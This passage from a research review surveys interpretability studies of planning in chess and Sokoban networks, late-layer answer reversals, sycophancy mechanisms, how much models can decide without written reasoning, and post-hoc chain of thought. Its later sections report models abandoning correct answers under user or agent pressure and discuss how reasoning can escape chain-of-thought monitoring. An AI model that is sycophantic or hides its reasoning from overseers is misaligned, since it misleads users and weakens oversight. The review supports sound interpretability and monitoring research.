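Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play three moves deep. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied similar methods to lines of five and seven moves in the same network, and grouped the puzzles by which moves share a landing square. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had some effect in most groups. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though higher than on a random network. Seven moves is therefore probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

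The head in layer 12 mattered most when the first two moves landed on the same square and the third landed on another. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. In longer lines, the head also responded to the first pattern when it came later, for example at moves three to five. This might well be look-ahead reusing one mechanism at different depths, but it might also be a detector for captures followed by a move elsewhere. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

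Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles where it assigned about equal probability to two first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This fits with Leela comparing the lines by where they lead, since disrupting a later step in one line should favor the other. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, but a heuristic based only on the immediate merits of each first move would not produce them.

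A newer Leela network seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel, probably in part because its output layer reads each move from its own pair of squares. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approximated the network's layers with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many have a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". By removing features one at a time, they found the hundred that most affected each candidate move. The top two moves in a position shared roughly 13 of their hundred features, or about 7% of all the features in the two sets combined. When Leela was confident in its first choice, that percentage was below 2%.

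In one of their examples, White can give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues found that the network represents the relevant facts. When they copied the activation for "an enemy rook covers this square" onto h7, so that the pawn there appeared defended, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. When they removed the feature that represents White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. The g2 pawn has no bearing on the checkmate, and Lin and colleagues think the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations around it. A procedure that checked for checkmate and played it would ignore that pawn. This is a single position, but it shows that other considerations in the weights can outweigh a calculation only one move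 long.

### Playing at a higher level in the same network

If look-ahead takes up successive layers, stronger play might depend more on the later ones. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested this in Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players. Its input includes a requested rating, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert. The version in the experiment had eight layers of 16 attention heads. Litman removed each head in turn, recorded the change in a chosen move's score, and calculated the average layer at which removal mattered:

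$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from removing heads in layer $\ell$. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the requested rating from 700 to 2500 moved this centre between 0.52 and 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the piece. Knight forks moved the most.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the shift does not come from longer calculation, although Litman notes its similarity to human players, who plan further ahead as they improve. The centre also moved deeper for quiet moves that create no threat, and by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders, to which the network assigns lower probability at higher ratings. After Litman subtracted the shift of the best other move in the same position, the shift for puzzle solutions was 0.15 layers for mate in one and 0.12 for mate in three, which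 are statistically indistinguishable. If the later layers were calculating further ahead, the shift should have been larger for mate in three.

For knight forks, much of the change came from two later heads whose effect grew four- to eightfold. One appears to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack both it and another piece. This looks more like recognizing the geometry of a fork than calculating the moves after it. Deeper layers can evidently make a network's heuristics more precise, so the fact that they are used more at higher ratings isn't evidence of look-ahead.

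### A Sokoban agent with time to think

Leela's policy network must finish any calculation in one forward pass. A network that keeps a memory between moves can calculate for longer. This helps in Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious.

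Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent in 2019. It learns from rewards by model-free reinforcement learning, without a separate program that predicts the results of its actions. Most later work examines a version with three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square on the grid. Before each move, the agent runs through all three layers three times (each run is called a tick), and the memory carries over to the next move.

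Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for such sequences, they trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the next box to leave it will go and from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if either happens. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, but did far better than probes that used the board itself.

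When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows over the whole board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first moves of a level, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a short route that was blocked and formed a longer one. The researchers illustrate this evaluation of plans with selected examples, but the evidence that plans influence behaviour is quantitative.

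The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on squares along the short route. They also added the probe's direction for the first step of the long route at one square, until the agent had taken that step. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used directions from probes with random weights, scaled to a similar size.

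| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot among the random probes, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The edits specified only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest itself. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route.

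These levels were simple and made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a more precise edit on difficult levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases, leaving out pushes that would obviously trap the box. Changing the planned direction of the agent itself worked much less often (7% and 21% on the same two measures), so the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it.

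### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 grids, called channels. Many channels directly contain part of the plan. One, for example, is high at each square from which a box will move right. The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

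The network updates each square from its neighbours using small grids of weights called kernels. These build a plan in four ways:

1. Kernels that read the board switch on path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Plan-extension kernels pass this activation on to the next square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The kernels for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so routes turn mostly when they can't continue.
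3. Obstacles add negative activation, which stops a route from extending through them. The extension kernels can also carry this negative activation back along the route, so that a dead end fades and another route can replace it.
4. If two routes would push a box from the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last mechanism on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route soon suppressed the other. When they zeroed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

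This mechanism explains why extra thinking time helps. A route grows by only a few squares per tick, so a long one may still be incomplete when the agent has to act. In the 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, making the agent wait for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the increase was larger on levels with longer solutions. When the agent failed a level without the wait that it could solve with it, it tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the level. The decoded plan became longer and more accurate during the wait. Waiting much longer did not help further, and success dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

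The agent also learned to gain time by walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo. Its decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers changed the training to penalize standing still less than moving, the agent replaced some of its circling with standing still but delayed for the same total number of steps.

Training penalized the agent 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels don't give longer routes lower values. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The preference for short routes depends on how fast the kernels extend a path, so someone who searched the path channels for a step penalty would miss it.

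### Planning or local heuristics

The view that these networks contain only local heuristics, which together resemble planning, is partly true for Sokoban. Each kernel follows a rule about neighbouring squares, roughly "if a box moves right from here, it will probably move right from the next square too". But many local rules, applied repeatedly, can carry out a larger procedure. Ordinary programs find a path through a maze this way, by marking the neighbours of squares they have already reached. So the relevant test is whether something far along the route can change the first move.

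A collection of one-step reactions to the board would not explain the DRC's behavior in Sokoban. A wall at the end of a route can weaken the whole route, the plan improves when the network has time without new observations, and edits to the plan change what the agent does over a whole level. The network also does well on some boards much larger than the 10×10 grids it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying its extension kernels by 1.4, which let longer routes stay active. Rules tied to familiar layouts would be unlikely to work on a board that much larger. But the network needed this adjustment to solve the level, so its procedure has a limited range as trained.

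It is less clear whether the procedure counts as search. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers could not find a value for each plan in the activations, and the benefit of thinking time did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The 2025 paper, by several of the same researchers, found two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects between them. These findings are compatible if the agent chooses by the strength and timing of the routes without predicting the value of each. In that case, the agent plans, but uses built-in heuristics to select a plan.

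The evidence for chess is less complete. Heuristics about the current position alone don't easily explain why the third move's square matters so much, or why damage to a later move in one line helps the alternative. But nobody has yet described Leela's algorithm at the level of its weights, and a network that stored many tactical patterns, each several moves long, could produce some of the same results. Both the dependence on particular arrangements of squares and the checkmate that Leela underrated because of an irrelevant pawn fit that explanation. The evidence supports look-ahead of a few moves in sharp, nearly forced positions. The 22,500 puzzles are only 2.5% of a collection that was already tactical, so they are weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

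The Sokoban findings hold beyond a single network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network with a different design and no memory between moves. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Leela and the DRC both keep separate activations for each square of the board, which gave the researchers an obvious place to look for a future move and may also have made look-ahead easier to learn. Language models don't organize their activations by board square, and Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from their results.

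## When a stored preference overrides the computed move

The evidence for look-ahead in Leela's policy network comes mostly from puzzles the network solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles it gets wrong even though an earlier layer ranks the right move first. They traced most of these "forgotten puzzles" to a preference for safe play. Theirs is one of the few studies that follow a stored judgment from a pattern of errors to an intervention.

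### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

The adapted logit lens gives a full set of move probabilities after each of the network's 15 layers, which the paper numbers from 0 to 14. In one puzzle, Black is losing but can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The readings for three of Black's moves were:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
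| Queen captures on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen captures on h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The network retreats the queen. Its value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat, but the network produces these estimates only when it receives the later positions as input.

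To collect more cases, Sandmann and colleagues used the filters from the original look-ahead study. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each later move of the solution once the earlier moves have been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the original filters. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

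An early layer can rank the right move first by coincidence. In the example, four queen captures share 98% of the probability at layer 0, so that layer seems to favour captures in general, and one of them happens to win. The researchers therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where the test was possible, patching the landing square of the third move had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. A probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the example, cutting the single attention link that carries information back from the third move lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

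These results show that look-ahead is active in most forgotten puzzles, but not that it produced the right answer in the middle layers. A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the one link displaced the right move in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for the most active other link in the same attention head. Also cutting a second link, which partly backs up the first, raised the figure to 44.4%. Sandmann and colleagues regard these numbers as lower bounds, since the information can also travel by other routes. So in at least a large minority of these cases, the network computed the solution and then played a different move. In the rest, the middle layers may have been right for shallower reasons.

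The right move often loses its lead very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, it still led after the last layer's attention step. Only that layer's feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, remained.

### Measuring what a layer prefers

Because quiet moves had replaced sacrifices, the researchers suspected a preference for safety. To measure safety independently of the network, they used the hand-written scoring rules in Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the chess engine. Those rules score properties such as king safety and threats separately, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

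Let $c(s)$ be the score of position $s$ on concept $c$, from the point of view of the player to move. If move $m$ leads to position $s'$, it changes the concept by $\Delta c_m = c(s') - c(s)$, still from that player's point of view. The concept preference of layer $\ell$ is the average change, weighted by the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$ that the layer gives to each legal move:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

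Suppose a position has three legal moves. A quiet move improves king safety by 40 centipawns, an exchange leaves it unchanged, and a sacrifice lowers it by 60. A middle layer that gives these moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 has a concept preference of $0.2 \times 40 - 0.6 \times 60 = -28$. If a later layer gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its preference is $0.7 \times 40 - 0.1 \times 60 = +22$, so it favours king safety more. This measure uses only the move probabilities and each move's effect on king safety, so it doesn't show whether either layer represents king safety, which a probe would test.

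Sandmann and colleagues averaged the measure over 10,000 positions from games between computer programs. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Many concepts are zero in many positions, which pulls the averages towards zero, so the trend across layers is more informative than a comparison between two concepts.

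The trend alone is weak evidence that the preference causes the errors, because the late layers also play much better chess, and stronger play may simply be more careful. To test for causation, the researchers had to change the preference.

### Steering against safe play

They first calculated how a small change to the activations at a given layer would alter the concept preference of the network's final output. Averaging this gradient over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares gave one direction per concept and layer. They then added the direction to the activations at every square:

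$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\,\bar{n}_\ell\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{c,\ell},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ stands for the activations at one square, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{c,\ell}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the preference.

Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 had the largest effect. The researchers chose the strength of this change on a random half of the 10,000 general puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With a fixed strength of $\alpha = -0.5$ on the full set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. The researchers also tested this setting on the separate collection of forgotten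 puzzles, which they had not used to choose it. After they removed 53 puzzles that also appeared in the general set, the network solved 71.7% of the rest.

A strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the average activation, which is a large change. Random directions with their strength tuned the same way did far worse, so disturbing the network in general does not explain the gain. Steering opposite to the safe direction also helped for the other three safety-related concepts, although changing the weight on the player's own king safety worked only in the last layers.

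A more serious objection is that steering may just make the network favor sacrifices in general. Puzzle collections are full of sacrifices that work, so this bias would raise the score without recovering any suppressed solution. Some of this probably happened, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Sandmann and colleagues tested the objection by measuring how well each Stockfish concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidate moves. Concepts that separated them better tended to steer better, but the correlation was moderate (0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles). Three of the four safety concepts also worked clearly better than this relationship predicted.

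Steering gives further evidence that safe play overrides solutions the network has already found. Raising the weight on the enemy king's vulnerability at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles from the general set. The probability of the solution stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain (in log odds) appeared in the final layer. If the change had helped the network find better moves, the probability should have risen through the middle layers.

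This is good evidence for a stored judgment in the sense used here. One direction, calculated from ordinary games, changes choices in thousands of unrelated positions, and most of the errors it corrects are biased the same way. It doesn't prove that the network contains a single weight on safety, since the gradient would also reflect the sum of many separate rules that favour safe moves.

### Whether training asked for the error

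Leela's policy might prefer safe moves because the search it was trained to copy also prefers them. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's training data. The resulting targets put an average of 93.1% of their weight on the right move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. The policy after layer 13 was closer to the target, as measured by the training loss, than the final output was in 77.5% of cases.

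The training objective would therefore have penalized the override if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. The preference appears to be a rule that worked well in the network's training games and that the network then applied to positions where the rule fails. More accurate search targets would not fix this unless the training games also included more positions of this kind.

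Removing the last layer would be a bad repair, because the last layers improve play overall. In the tournament between layers, the policy after layer 13 had a rating of 1670, about 600 points below the full network's. On the puzzles that the full network solves, it ranked the right first move on top only 76.7% of the time. The researchers selected both these puzzles and the forgotten ones by the full network's answer, so the comparison favours the full network on the solved puzzles and the earlier layer on the forgotten ones.

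The rating gain doesn't measure how much the safety preference contributes, because the last layer also does many other things. The preference plausibly helps on average, since most sacrifices in ordinary games lose material for nothing. The 129 puzzles that the network failed only when steered also suggest that caution sometimes leads it to the right move. The steering results are for puzzles, so they don't show that a less cautious network would win more games.

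In normal use, Leela's search corrects much of the problem, but a system that acts on its policy alone has no search to correct it. The engine found the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searched 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it searched 2,048. An engine that took its policy from layer 13 needed less search, reaching 75.3% with 8 positions.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge three main limits. The safety concepts come from Stockfish and cover only one move ahead, so they may not match what the network represents. The causal tests cover one network, although forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks. The researchers also can't yet say which weights implement the preference or how it overrides the calculated move.

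### Late changes of answer in language models

Similar reversals appear in language models, where the competing influence is usually something in the prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models labeled examples followed by a new case to classify. In some prompts, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way, such as all positive reviews being labeled negative. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the labels were right or wrong. It then diverged sharply at a certain depth, which in GPT-J was between layers 13 and 14 for nearly all tasks.

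Given wrong examples, GPT-J classified 37.4% of new cases correctly, averaged over 14 tasks. Disabling everything after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.7%, and disabling only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well. Five late heads were found to copy labels from earlier examples. Removing them narrowed the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% and had little effect when the examples were right.

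The parallel with chess is only partial. Even with its late layers disabled, GPT-J stayed far below the 65.5% accuracy it reached with correct examples, so the earlier layers did not simply hold the right answer. The effect was also much smaller in GPT-NeoX, a larger model, where disabling the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point. Finally, nobody wants Leela to miss a checkmate, but someone who consistently labels positive reviews as negative may want the language model to follow those labels.

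Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a closer match, because the model gives up a fact it can otherwise state. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven models multiple-choice questions and added a sentence in which the user names a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens showed the model's preference shifting towards the user's answer around layers 16 to 19.

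Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge in the deeper layers. But they also report that, once the user has stated an opinion, the model never strongly prefers the correct answer at any layer. In the chess example, the winning move reached 88% before it fell, whereas here the opinion seems to prevent the right answer from forming. Their patching experiment doesn't locate the cause, because they swapped activations at the end of the network, where the answer is nearly complete.

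*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) looked for an earlier cause in the same model. The researchers used questions that the model answers correctly when no opinion is given but gets wrong after the user states a false one. For each question, they copied the activations at the last prompt position from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. Copying at a very early layer changed nothing, because later layers brought the opinion in again. From about layer 12, copying began to restore the right answer, so the opinion must already have reached that position by then. In a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two answers instead of stating an opinion, and copying had an effect only from layer 17, where the model begins to select its answer.

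The logit lens missed the first stage because the opinion was not yet in the form of an answer. A late change in the readings can therefore have an early cause, which an auditor may miss by intervening only where the change becomes visible. When Chen and colleagues disabled a small set of early attention heads that carry the opinion, sycophancy fell substantially, while accuracy on questions without an opinion fell only slightly. The heads that mattered were mostly the same when the questions had no answer letters and when the user described the answer without naming it. In two other models, the signal was spread over more heads.

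When the user asks only "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, Chen and colleagues found a largely different set of heads, several of which strongly encode the model's original, correct answer. They conclude that these heads suppress it. This is more like the chess result, since the network has found the right answer and something then counteracts it. However, the evidence for suppression is weaker because it relies on probes.

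In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model gave in to pressure from a panel of other AI agents on between 76% and nearly 100% of questions, depending on how the prompt presented the panel. The researchers had trained a probe to read the correct answer from the last layer in runs without pressure. Under pressure from the panels, the probe's accuracy fell to between 0.5% and 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So the probe was reading a wrong answer where it used to read the right one. The right answer may still be elsewhere in the activations, but a probe trained only on runs without pressure would not find it.

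## What language models decide without writing it down

When a user pressures a language model, it can change its answer within a single forward pass, before it writes a word. An auditor who relies on the model's chain of thought would miss this. How much else the auditor would miss depends on how hard a problem the model can solve without writing anything down.

### How much fits without a chain of thought

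Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the paper's co-authors. The paper tests 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, the use of software tools, and skills that matter for safety, such as hiding a message in ordinary text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

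The researchers express each model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for a task that the model completes half the time. To find it, they fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off. With a horizon of 3 minutes and $\beta = 1$, for example, a model would solve 75% of one-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions.

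Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about 3 minutes. This horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). If the central trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An earlier study by the AI evaluation organization METR found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

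The human times are the weakest part of this estimate. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others, but they had Claude Opus 4.7 guess the rest. The trend stayed roughly the same when they kept only the questions with measured times. It was also similar when, instead of human time, they used the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve each question in eight attempts. On this measure, GPT-5.5 reaches about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days.

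A task that takes a person three minutes may involve less than three minutes of reasoning, because the person may spend most of that time looking for a fact or a method that the model has memorized. Some of the benchmarks do test factual recall. On the other hand, reasoning models rarely have to answer in this format, so the test may underestimate them. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term planning. They don't claim that current models hide their reasoning.

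### Combining two facts

A model that answers immediately can fail a question that a person could answer in a few seconds. For example, answering "What is the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born?" requires knowing that she was born in Poland and that Poland's capital is Warsaw. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models often failed such questions even when they answered each step correctly on its own.

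The limited number of layers explains some of these failures. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments by Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that early layers identify the linking entity (Poland) and later layers use it to find the answer. If the model identifies Poland too late, the remaining layers may be unable to look up its capital. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and running the model from there. This can correct the answer, which suggests that the model had the information but too few layers left to use it.

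Other failures have different causes. Yu and colleagues (2025) found cases where the signal for the linking entity outweighs the signal for the answer. In the example, this would make the model reply "Poland". Yang and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-2 models reliably recall the linking entity but often fail to use it in the second step.

Correct answers can also mislead, because a correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that the model took two steps. Asked for the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born, a model could answer "Warsaw" because it associates her name with the city, her birthplace, without representing Poland. Yang and colleagues (2025) looked in the activations for the linking entity, which is Poland in this example. They found it when a model reasoned in two steps, but not on questions that allowed a shortcut. Without the shortcuts, performance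 dropped by nearly a factor of three.

Even when a model takes both steps, it may not take them in the order of its layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that it does, and the small networks that learned to count without writing also seemed to work largely in parallel. The number of layers still limits the model. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems in one pass if the number of consecutive steps they need grows with the input. Longer chains are also harder to learn. Pan and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues (2025) that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

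### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Language models seem to use many heuristics to do simple arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models had no special training in arithmetic, and the researchers used only numbers that each model reads and writes as a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B).

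The researchers first used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for these prompts. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward steps in the second half of the network produce the answer. When they replaced the activations everywhere else with their averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer.

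They then examined individual neurons, the units that make up a feed-forward step. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No single neuron gives the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those that end in 8, and a third raises those below 165. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three.

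To classify the neurons, the researchers compared the prompts that activated each neuron with the prompts a simple rule would pick out, and counted an overlap above 60% as a match. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed a recognizable rule. They also removed the neurons for one rule at a time and checked accuracy on prompts the rule covers and on other prompts. They conclude that a "bag of heuristics" explains most of the models' accuracy, and that the models neither memorize every sum nor follow a general algorithm.

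The 60% threshold is loose enough that some neurons may do more than their rule describes. The researchers also studied only prompts that the models completed correctly. Each prompt needed a single operation, so there were no intermediate results to find, and the results don't conflict with the evidence for intermediate steps in two-step questions. The line between heuristics and an algorithm is also blurry here, because enough narrow rules could together cover every case.

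Heuristics seem to cause errors when a problem needs several operations. Pan and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues (2025), in which models that reasoned without writing out their steps often treated operations as if their order made no difference. Their performance collapsed when the premises came in a random order. This probably results from how the models learned, not from a general limit of a forward pass, because GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model, learned nine-digit multiplication by internalizing written steps.

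### Reading steps from latent tokens

Some models, called latent reasoning models, take extra steps by feeding their final-layer activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a word. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested two methods of training such models, Coconut and CODI, on GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with about a billion weights. Each trained model produced six of these inputs, called latent tokens, before answering.

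On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers skipped the latent reasoning. Latent reasoning models had often outperformed models that answered immediately, but only the latent reasoning models had trained on written solutions. When the researchers trained single models to answer with or without latent reasoning, the advantage almost disappeared. Most of the benefit had evidently come from training on the written steps, as with other forms of internalization.

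On grade-school arithmetic problems, the models did need at least some of their latent tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the solution steps there. They used the logit lens to find the ten most likely words for each latent token. They then worked backwards from the answer of a known correct solution, checking that the numbers in each step appeared before their result. One problem asks how long Carmen takes to do 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The words for successive latent tokens included 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70.

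This search found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, and less often in the ones they got wrong. With ten candidates per position, the search could find a solution by chance, so the researchers compared the results with a search for solutions to other problems of the same length. They also developed a method that doesn't need a known solution. It proposes a step, changes the numbers in the prompt, and checks whether the decoded numbers change as that step predicts. This confirmed a solution for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones.

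The training method limits how far these findings apply. Coconut replaces written steps with latent tokens one at a time, so there is an obvious token where each step could be stored. A model trained only on final answers might not arrange its reasoning this way. Neither search method establishes whether the answer depends on the numbers found.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

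A model may already lean toward an answer before it writes out its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a description.

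The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these separately over questions that the model went on to answer with yes and with no, and used the difference as a probe:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}.$$

A new question gets a high score if its activations point in a similar direction to $\mathbf{w}$. The AUC is the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also replaced the written reasoning with dots and checked whether the model changed its answer. The first two columns of numbers below are averages over the five models, and the last is the range.

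| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points | 2–14% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 0–2% |
| Sports | 0.910 | +9.4 points | 10–52% |
| Logic | 0.748 | +9.7 points | 0–20% |

Cox and colleagues find that the answer is generally easiest to read before the model reasons on tasks where reasoning helps least. Sports questions fit this pattern less well, because reasoning helps almost as much as it does in logic, yet the probes are far more accurate. In Gemma 2 9B, the sports probe had an AUC of 0.956, but 52% of the answers changed without the reasoning. So an answer can be readable in advance without being final. A probe may also succeed because the model's first impression and its reasoning independently reach the same correct answer.

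To test whether the direction influences the answer, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often flipped correct answers, and did so more effectively than adding random directions of the same length. Sometimes the model then wrote a false premise that supported the wrong answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then answered that they weren't.

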